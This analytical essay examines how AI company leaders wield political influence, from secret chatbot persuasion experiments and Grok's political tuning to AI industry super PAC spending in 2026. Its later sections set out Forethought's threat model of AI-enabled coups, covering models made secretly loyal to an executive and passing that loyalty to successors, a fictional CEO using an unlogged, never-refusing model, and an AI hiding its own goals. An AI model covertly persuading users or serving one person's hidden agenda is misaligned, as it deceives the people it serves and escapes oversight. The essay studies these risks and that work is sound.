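Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of secret influence with a chatbot they built. They recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them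 had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, the share rose to only 60%.

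The lack of openings only partly explains why the secret persuasion had so little effect. If it had no effect on people who never saw it, its average effect on those who did was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A brief remark in an answer about something else apparently persuades much less than a whole conversation. The result is reassuring, but it concerns one policy that few politicians discuss. The true effect on support could also have been as large as 3.7 points, enough to decide many elections. And if people ask the chatbot about politics themselves, its owner does not have to wait for an opening to persuade them.

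A Pew Research Center survey in October 2026, cited by Сизов, found that only 8% of Americans used chatbots for election information. If all of them supported one presidential candidate and had a conversation as effective as the one in favor of Harris, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale (0.08 × 3.9). This could matter in a very close race, especially if more people begin to ask chatbots for advice, but nobody has shown that Grok or any other chatbot changed the result of an election.

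### Influence without proof of a secret loyalty

Musk's public corrections show that an owner's political wishes can influence a chatbot used by millions of people. They do not show that Grok has a concealed and lasting loyalty to him, and several findings are evidence against it. When Fortune asked about Musk in February 2025, Grok said that he amplified disinformation. That July, Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found that Grok treated Musk's companies more harshly than any other model tested did. Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similar races where it had spent nothing. They detected no extra slant in the first group's biographies, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

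A carefully hidden loyalty might not appear in any of these tests. But the known attempts to change Grok's politics were crude, and users could often find them by reading the prompt, watching the searches or noticing strange replies. xAI then backed down on the instruction about Musk and Trump, the claims about South Africa and the searches for Musk's views, but not on making Grok less "woke", which it advertised. Public exposure restrained xAI only when the change was embarrassing. A developer that could alter a model's politics more precisely would leave much less for users to notice.

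## AI companies' election spending and staff opposition at OpenAI

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent heavily on the political fight over AI regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits. The largest network they funded copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used two years earlier.

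### Fairshake's method

Fairshake is a super PAC funded mainly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. With its affiliates, it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the group's method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want strict rules for its industry, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

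Early in 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Its advertisements attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency. She finished third in the primary. The group then spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees banking. When Brown lost, Fairshake said it was "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

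Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he might well have lost anyway. But Fairshake could gain influence even if its spending changed no results, because other legislators could not be sure that the spending had made no difference. White thinks much of the industry's leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear that it could defeat them. This influence is cheap, since $10 million spread over the 535 members of Congress who could learn from Porter's example is less than $19,000 each.

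In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a bill the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Fear of Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, may explain some of those votes, but senators could also have thought the market needed rules. Such fear would have its strongest effect on bills that legislators never propose, which nobody can count.

### Leading the Future

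Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, closely resembles Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, helps run it, and Andreessen Horowitz is again a main funder. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also contributed.

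The group wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It works through a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending, also lists a nonprofit that does not publicly report its finances and a super PAC called Building the Future, which promoted data centers from mid-October.

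The network's advertisements contained little about AI policy. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The donors apparently cared about the candidates' positions on AI and chose whatever message would help each one win.

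Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but they may be hiding whom they pay. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that advocates stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC. It alleges that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending that year, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both companies were registered on the same day with mail centers as their addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies by late October.

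Super PACs must report who receives their money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that the two companies are shells that pass the money on to the real suppliers. The group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the suppliers may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Hiding the suppliers also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares a consultant with a candidate, which is one way supposedly independent groups can coordinate. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, and the claim that it broke the law remains an allegation.

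### Meta's state campaigns

Meta concentrated on state elections because states had passed most of the American laws on AI. In August and September 2025 it founded a super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, starting in Texas and Illinois, where it had set up one group to support Republicans and another to support Democrats.

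Meta said it wanted to elect state politicians who would support American leadership in AI and let parents decide how their children use apps. Both aims suited a company facing state bills on AI and on children's use of social media. Reporters could easily trace the money because it came from Meta itself, but a voter who saw an advertisement from the "American Technology Excellence Project" might not have guessed that Meta had paid for it. Spending on state races also makes sense because advertising seems to matter more in elections for lower offices.

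### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organization is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The network also has one super PAC for each party and a third called Public First. It wants AI companies to be more open about their models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a strong national standard. It also favors export controls on AI chips and rules on the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

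Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12. Many journalists wrongly reported that the money would help fund election advertisements. About two months later, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). It disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said openly that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

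The restriction is less strict than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Tax rules do not necessarily count such an advertisement as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic's money could also indirectly allow more election spending. A nonprofit like Public First Action must usually keep political activity below half of its total spending, so spending $40 million on public education would let it spend almost as much from other donors on elections. Nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this.

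Anthropic's leaders and employees also gave their own money, which campaigns could use. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $2.2 million from Amodei and five employees. In April the company set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

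Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had given only a quarter of the total by then, and the sources of most of the rest are not public.

### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly who ran for the US House in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025.

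It argued that laws like his would create a patchwork of state rules that would slow American companies in their competition with China. Its advertisements to Manhattan Democrats instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to ICE. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and that a Palantir co-founder was helping to fund the attacks. He told voters that the industry wanted to make an example of him.

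By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First had just put in $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, more had been spent for him than against him, with Stan putting the final figures at about $15 million and more than $8.1 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bloomberg reported a total of more than $29 million, which probably includes spending by other groups.

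Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but his loss is poor evidence that the spending worked, because his side spent nearly twice as much. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. Bores later told The Intercept that he thought the fight had made AI a more prominent issue.

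The race was an ambiguous warning to other legislators. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill could now expect opponents to spend millions of dollars on attack advertisements, but could expect supporters to spend even more. Fairshake's targets in 2024 had no comparable group supporting them.

### The November results

After the Bores primary, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the industry had realized how unpopular it was, particularly because of data centers. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

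Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had just over $20 million left. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the elections "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was a bad year for Republicans whatever their views on AI, and most of those that either network backed in close races lost.

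Estimates of AI groups' total spending on the 2026 elections range from $72 million to $79 million. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reports that groups that wanted less regulation spent nearly $28 million of the lower figure. Supporters of safeguards therefore probably spent more on candidates than their opponents, although Transformer had expected them to be badly outspent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

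### How to win 92% of races

Fairshake still presented 2026 as a success. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In White's breakdown by how close the races were expected to be, which covers one race fewer, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

A group that knew nothing about politics could do almost as well. If it backed the favorite in the same 74 safe races and chose at random in the other 18, it would expect to win 74 + 9 = 83 of 92 races, or 90%. It could raise the rate further by making small donations to more safe candidates.

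Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, considerably more than it spent against him in 2024, and he won. His win makes Fairshake's claim to have removed him in 2024 less convincing, though it doesn't show that the money had no effect, because 2026 was a far better year for Democrats.

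Donations to safe candidates can still earn goodwill from people who will be in Congress for years. A high success rate also helps the group if legislators don't look closely at it, because the method depends on legislators believing the group can end careers.

### Brockman and OpenAI's employees

Greg Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, and that September he and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Brockman said he was acting in a personal capacity, and told Wired that he had made the donations to support OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. According to The Wall Street Journal, some OpenAI employees saw the support for Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

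Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million in all. In February 2026, the group told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The money did not arrive, and in May Brockman said in an interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a statement the company was about to publish (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it had no control over Leading the Future, and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also said that groups working on AI policy should be honest about whom they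 represent.

Ten days later, Brockman told employees on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July, some OpenAI employees pledged a total of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The public learned that Brockman had dropped the second gift only when The New York Times reported it on September 30.

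The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in saying so. Brockman's message is better evidence because he wrote it to colleagues rather than to the press, and the only reason for regret he gave in the part that became public was the harm to them. But he had missed the March deadline well before OpenAI's statement, and his disagreements with the group may have been enough to stop him.

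OpenAI's employees could not forbid Brockman to spend his own fortune, but they had leverage over him because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, who can easily find work at a rival. Meta's employees objected to Zuckerberg's moderation changes in January 2025, but he kept the changes. Brockman had less at stake because he was giving up a donation, not a company policy. His withdrawal did little to stop Leading the Future, which ended the year with almost as much unspent money as he had withheld.

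### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's staff already had reason to question its treatment of critics. In 2025, while fighting Musk's lawsuit to stop it from converting into a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, at least seven by NBC News's count. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and responding to one can be expensive for a small organization even if it has nothing to hide.

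A sheriff's deputy delivered one of OpenAI's subpoenas to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI requested information about any connection with Musk, but also Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode was then supporting. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received similar demands, although his group had taken no part in the case.

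Kwon said that Encode's brief supporting Musk raised the question of who was funding the group, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. This is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode whether Musk paid it, but it does not fully explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill, or why it subpoenaed groups that had stayed out of the lawsuit. OpenAI may have honestly suspected that Musk was behind its critics, but it demanded far more than it needed to find out. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

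### The same tests for each company

Each company's policy aims overlap with its business interests. The single national rulebook that Leading the Future wants would spare OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's other investments the cost of complying with different state laws, and Meta would benefit from friendlier state legislatures. Anthropic argues that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. The transparency rules would do that, since Anthropic wants them to apply only to developers of the most powerful models. But Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require, so they might burden its rivals more. It also asks the government to curb "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Such a curb would directly protect Anthropic's products. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic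 of scaring people to get regulations that would favor it. But that motive doesn't easily explain why Anthropic supports giving the government power to block its own models from release.

None of the three has been fully open about its political money. Meta gave its own money to groups with uninformative names. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future appeared in public filings, but the group let people expect a second $25 million for months after he had decided against giving it. Anthropic announced its first gift immediately but did not correct the widespread belief that it would pay for election advertisements. According to Transformer, this probably helped Public First look like a serious opponent. Because the contest depends partly on fear, both networks gained when people expected them to spend money that they did not have or could not use.

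OpenAI can say that it gave nothing to super PACs, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a political nonprofit. Principle may not fully explain this difference. The ban on contributions by federal contractors that prompted Transformer's question may also apply to OpenAI, which has worked for the Defense Department since 2025. OpenAI can also benefit from political spending without paying for it, because its president is among the largest donors to a group that shares many of the company's policy interests.

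The industry's defenders say legislators need its help. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, argues that rules written without the people who build AI would be poorly informed and soon out of date. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that governments lack expertise, but thinks the campaign finance system has destroyed the trust they need to work with companies. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, would let companies provide information but not write the rules. Leamer's argument is a good reason for Congress to invite AI researchers to testify, but it does little to justify paying for advertisements about a candidate's old job at Palantir.

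## What the cases suggest about the leaders of AI companies

Executives in the nine cases got quick results from things they controlled outright, and much less certain ones when they had to persuade voters or legislators.

| Case | Means | Apparent aim | Lawful or disputed | Open or concealed | Main result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and X's feed | Platform reach | Attention for himself; political aim unproven | Lawful in the US; European investigations continue | Concealed, and Musk denies it | Very likely boost to his own posts in 2023 | Possibly backlash and press coverage |
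| Musk in elections | Money and his audience on X | Conviction and business interests | Mostly lawful; lawsuits over paid petitions | Mostly open, some of it disclosed late | Trump won in 2024; Musk's main candidates lost in 2026 | Voters and opposing donors |
| Musk, Sacks and others in government | Public office | Smaller government, AI policy | Disputed in court | Partly concealed | Wide access to data, few proven savings | President and cabinet; courts only briefly |
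| SpaceX and Anthropic as military suppliers | Refusing service | Fear of nuclear war (Musk); principle (Amodei) | Refusals lawful; US penalties on Anthropic disputed | SpaceX's limits unclear to troops; Anthropic's in its contract | Failed Ukrainian attack; Pentagon turned to OpenAI | Later contracts, government penalties, a rival supplier |
| Zuckerberg and Meta | Platform reach and money | Civic aims, later also good relations with Trump | Lawful | Mixed | Slightly higher turnout in experiments; looser moderation | State bans on election grants; Oversight Board in part |
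| Campaigns against legislation | Messages in products, withdrawal of service | Mostly commercial | Mostly lawful; disputed in Brazil and Australia | Open | Several laws stopped or weakened, usually for a time | Legislators and redesigned laws |
| News organizations and TikTok | Ownership | Owners' views, business, approval of mergers | Lawful | Decisions open, motives disputed | Canceled endorsement; new leadership at CBS News | Protests by readers and journalists, with little effect |
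| Grok | A chatbot's training and instructions | Musk's political views | Mostly lawful; French allegations about its output | Partly concealed | Many answers moved right, some left | Users' discoveries and technical difficulty |
| AI companies in elections | Money | Policy goals and business interests | Mostly lawful; complaint to the FEC | Partly concealed | Few clear electoral gains | Opposing donors, unpopularity, OpenAI's staff |

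The methods that worked fastest were also among the hardest to detect. Outsiders needed audits, leaks or luck to learn about changes to X's feed, Grok's instructions or Starlink's coverage. A developer can also change an AI model quickly, and outsiders may not notice.

Most limits on the executives came from outside their companies. No board is known to have overruled an executive in any of the nine cases. Staff visibly affected the outcome only at OpenAI, where their opposition probably contributed to Brockman's decision to stop donating.

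### Executives who did little of the kind

Musk is the central figure in four of the nine cases and one of two central figures in a fifth, so the table reflects his character as much as that of technology executives in general.

The cases are also well known because they were striking, and several heads of comparable companies have done much less. Satya Nadella has run Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, since 2014. Evan Spiegel and his co-founder hold nearly all the votes at Snap, which has hundreds of millions of daily users, giving them even firmer control than Zuckerberg has at Meta. Demis Hassabis has led DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, since 2010. Microsoft and Google lobby heavily, and Snap, like Facebook, banned Trump after January 6. But none of the three men has a public record like Musk's of election spending, government office or politically altered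 products.

Controlling a platform or an AI laboratory therefore doesn't by itself turn an executive into a political campaigner. These three might not resist a greater temptation, though. Researchers have examined X far more closely than LinkedIn or Snapchat, so a quiet change to either feed might have gone unnoticed.

### How many billionaires seek office

Political ambition is common among the very rich. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) examined the careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7%) had held or sought formal political office, and 234 had held one. They won 158 of the 198 direct elections they ran in, presumably in part because they could choose favorable races.

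The rate was about 29% in autocracies and 5% in democracies. It was 3.7% in the United States, 21.3% in Russia and 36.4% in China. China accounts for 116 of the 242, and most of those 116 sat in parliamentary bodies with little power. Without China, the worldwide rate falls to 7.2% (126 of 1,753).

Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies take office to protect their fortunes or show loyalty to the ruler. In democracies they can usually get what they want through donations, media ownership and personal contacts, without having to campaign. To show how safely a billionaire can oppose a democratic government, the researchers note that Bezos became the world's richest person while his newspaper, The Washington Post, was criticizing Trump. That example looks weaker now that Bezos has canceled the paper's endorsement of Harris. Some American executives may now have the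 motives that the researchers associate with billionaires in autocracies.

The 11.7% figure leaves out most of what technology executives do in politics. It excludes advisory posts such as Michael Dell's seat on a presidential manufacturing council. The same rule would exclude Zuckerberg's seat on Trump's science council and Musk's role in DOGE, if the White House described that role correctly. Counting the 89 other billionaires the researchers found in informal posts raises the rate to about 16%.

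A rich person's decision to seek office is a poor guide to how they will use it. Billionaires who have led governments have differed widely in how they treated the limits on their power. Sebastián Piñera of Chile left office when his terms ended, and Andrej Babiš of the Czech Republic left after losing the 2021 election. Georgia, by contrast, has become much more authoritarian under the party that Bidzina Ivanishvili founded.

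### What lawful spending reveals

Conduct that many executives share is weak evidence that any one of them would seize power illegitimately given the chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of executives would do so, that 80% of these spend heavily on lawful politics, and that 40% of all other executives do too. Learning that an executive spends heavily on lawful politics would then raise the probability that he or she would seize power illegitimately from 1% to only about 2%.

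Under these assumptions, a group of 10,000 executives includes 100 would-be usurpers, 80 of whom spend heavily. Of the other 9,900 executives, 3,960 also spend heavily. If all we know about an executive is that he spends heavily, the probability that he is a would-be usurper is 80 ÷ 4,040, or about 2%. Knowing about the spending doubles the probability from 1%, but it is still low because so many harmless executives also spend heavily.

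An executive who stays out of politics could still be a would-be usurper. With the same numbers, 20 would-be usurpers and 5,940 others spend little, so the probability is about 0.3%. A patient usurper might also avoid politics deliberately, in which case the 80% figure is too high and staying out of politics is even less reassuring.

Several signs count as separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Three independent signs that each doubled the odds would raise a 1% probability to about 7.5%. But Musk's donations to Trump, his endorsement and his government post all belonged to one political alliance, so someone who already knew about the alliance would learn little more from each of them.

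### Conduct that would be stronger evidence

Strong evidence is conduct that would-be usurpers show far more often than other people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of would-be usurpers but only 1% of other executives would openly defy a final court order. An executive who did so would have a 23% chance of being a would-be usurper (30 ÷ 129).

When a company actually defies a court, the significance depends on the circumstances. X ignored Brazilian court orders for weeks, but then paid its fines and complied. In a dictatorship, a company that disobeys a court may be protecting its users. An executive who kept defying an independent court after losing the final appeal would be more worrying.

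Removing internal objectors is also ambiguous. Musk's staff cuts at Twitter removed people who might have objected to his plans, but the company was losing money, which could also explain the cuts. The leader of an AI company would find it harder to explain dismissing the people who check its models for hidden behavior while hiring everywhere else, and harder still if AI systems that answered only to the leader took over their work.

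The significance of concealment depends mostly on what the executive hides. A donor may hide a gift to avoid bad publicity, but there is hardly any innocent reason to train a model to secretly serve one person, so proof that a leader had ordered it would be close to decisive.

Other signs would appear only inside a company. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a fictional scenario called *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In it, the chief executive uses a model that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. He collects administrative permissions, then gets a few submissive employees to grant him the rest of the access he needs, supposedly for a secret investigation into spies. Each step could look harmless. Forethought expects that executives could justify unmonitored access as a way to save time or reduce legal risk.

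The public can therefore see donations and endorsements, which are weak evidence of whether someone would seize power, but not requests for access, which might be much stronger evidence. Employees and auditors are better placed to notice those requests.

### Why AI could remove the limits

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same fact as Anthropic's "many hands" argument, that even dictators need other people. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people and be loyal to one person.

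They describe how a company's chief executive might exploit this:

1. The executive replaces the employees who develop the company's models with obedient AI systems.
2. These systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation passes the loyalty on.
3. The armed forces adopt weapons and robots that the models helped to design.
4. The executive orders those systems to stage a coup.

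Someone with exclusive access to the most capable models could also use them to hack military systems, or to design and build weapons in secret.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says he thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing during the crisis. He explains that military coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that the rest of the army has already accepted them.

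Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. He says this is because trained soldiers have to operate the weapons, and because governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire with each other. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and if one company had a long lead in AI, its models might design everything the military bought.

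Of the limits seen in the nine cases, staff influence would probably weaken the most. If AI could do employees' work, they would lose the leverage that, as Brookings argues, comes from being scarce. Staff were already an unreliable limit. Zuckerberg kept his moderation changes despite employees' protests, and SpaceX employees reportedly obeyed an order to cut off Ukrainian troops. Staff can even protect a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

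Users had little influence over executives in these cases. Canadians kept using Facebook after it stopped carrying news, and Bezos did not reverse his decisions when subscribers left the Post. Users would have even less influence over the leader of an AI company whose power came from models that the company kept for itself.

Voters restrained Musk and the AI industry in 2026 by rejecting many of their candidates. Much more persuasive AI could change that, although chatbots that secretly tried to persuade people had little effect in the best experiment so far. An executive who commanded enough military force would not have to win elections.

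Courts can act only after someone sues, and their orders depend on officials who are willing to enforce them. A judge barred DOGE's staff from identifiable Social Security records about a month after they gained access. Forethought expects that once AI can improve itself, an enormous gap in capabilities could open within a few months, so a similarly slow ruling might come too late.

Governments were the strongest limit on these executives. The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours, and Trump passed his tax bill over Musk's objections. But Trump could not easily cancel SpaceX's contracts, because the government needed SpaceX's rockets. A government that depended on a single AI company for its defense would have less freedom to act against that company's leader.

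### The case against reading too much into the record

A sceptic can point out that the executives' conduct was mostly lawful, much of it was public, and it often failed. They bought advertisements, funded candidates, lobbied and accepted appointments from an elected president. They also mostly accepted defeat. For example, after the Democrats won in Texas, Musk called the new governor quite moderate.

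Seeking influence within a political system differs from overthrowing it. A friendly senator is useful to a company only as long as the Senate makes laws, and a billionaire's shares are worth little without courts to protect them. Most executives who are good at getting what they want under the existing rules have strong reasons to keep them.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, added that the heads of AI companies already live well and would be taking a strange risk. An AI system that could hide its loyalty to an executive might also be hiding its own goals, and the executive could end up handing power to it. Filan thought even a one-in-20 chance of that should deter most people. Davidson replied that companies already willing to sell their models everywhere would have accepted much of this risk, but agreed that leaders who worried about it might hesitate.

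The executives' restraint is weaker evidence than it appears, because none of them had the means to take over a major state. Someone willing to seize power behaves like everyone else when they have no opportunity to do it. Forethought suggests that many people might consider seizing power only if they had a clear chance.

Davidson cites Musk's changes to Grok as a sign that AI companies' leaders will use their models to gain somewhat more power, but he thinks they may stop short of an egregious act, such as building a secret loyalty into a model. The nine cases support the first claim well. None of them includes such an egregious act, but none of the executives had a model that could have made one worthwhile.

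### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

Some of the people who built OpenAI worried about each other for the same reason. In September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever were negotiating how to add a for-profit company to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that would grow to about 16 members, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

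On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the current plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create.

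They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them as saying they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. They asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI connected to his "political goals", though they also praised him as a counterweight to Musk. Musk replied nine minutes after they sent the email, saying that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI the following February.

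The emails are strong evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman feared, because the two men wrote them privately at the time. They are weaker evidence of what Musk or Altman intended, because the writers were bargaining over control of the company and admitted that the prospect of financial gain had influenced their own decisions. OpenAI (2024) also chose what to include when it later published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk was suing the company. In *The truth Elon left out*, the company accused Musk of quoting Brockman's private journal out of context.

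Musk never had to keep his promise to give up control of OpenAI. His firm control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, fits the suspicion that control matters a great deal to him, but it doesn't show what he would do with AGI.

Altman has since said publicly that he fears too few people could end up controlling AI, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears*. An honest leader and one who wanted to seize power would both have reason to say this, so the statement is little help in judging him.

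### Guesses at the probability

Members of the AI Futures Project have guessed how likely it is that the head of an AI company will use AI to become a dictator, assuming AI systems themselves don't take over. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, these guesses imply an overall probability of 1.8% to 18%.

The group's scenario shows how a chief executive could succeed but provides no evidence of how often one would try. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, and that one company is well ahead of the rest. It also assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and the group leaves readers to decide how plausible that is. The group thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover.

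Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". The estimate covers coups by heads of state as well as by companies. To explain it, he imagined two uncertain steps, each with a 40% probability, which together would give 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because there is more than one route to a coup.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), gives more detailed estimates. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, the author estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company but no head of government account for only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

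All of these numbers are informed guesses that nobody can check against experience, since no AI-enabled coup has happened. Their rough agreement adds little confidence because they are not independent. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's study and thanked its three authors for their help, and nonplus's estimates appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

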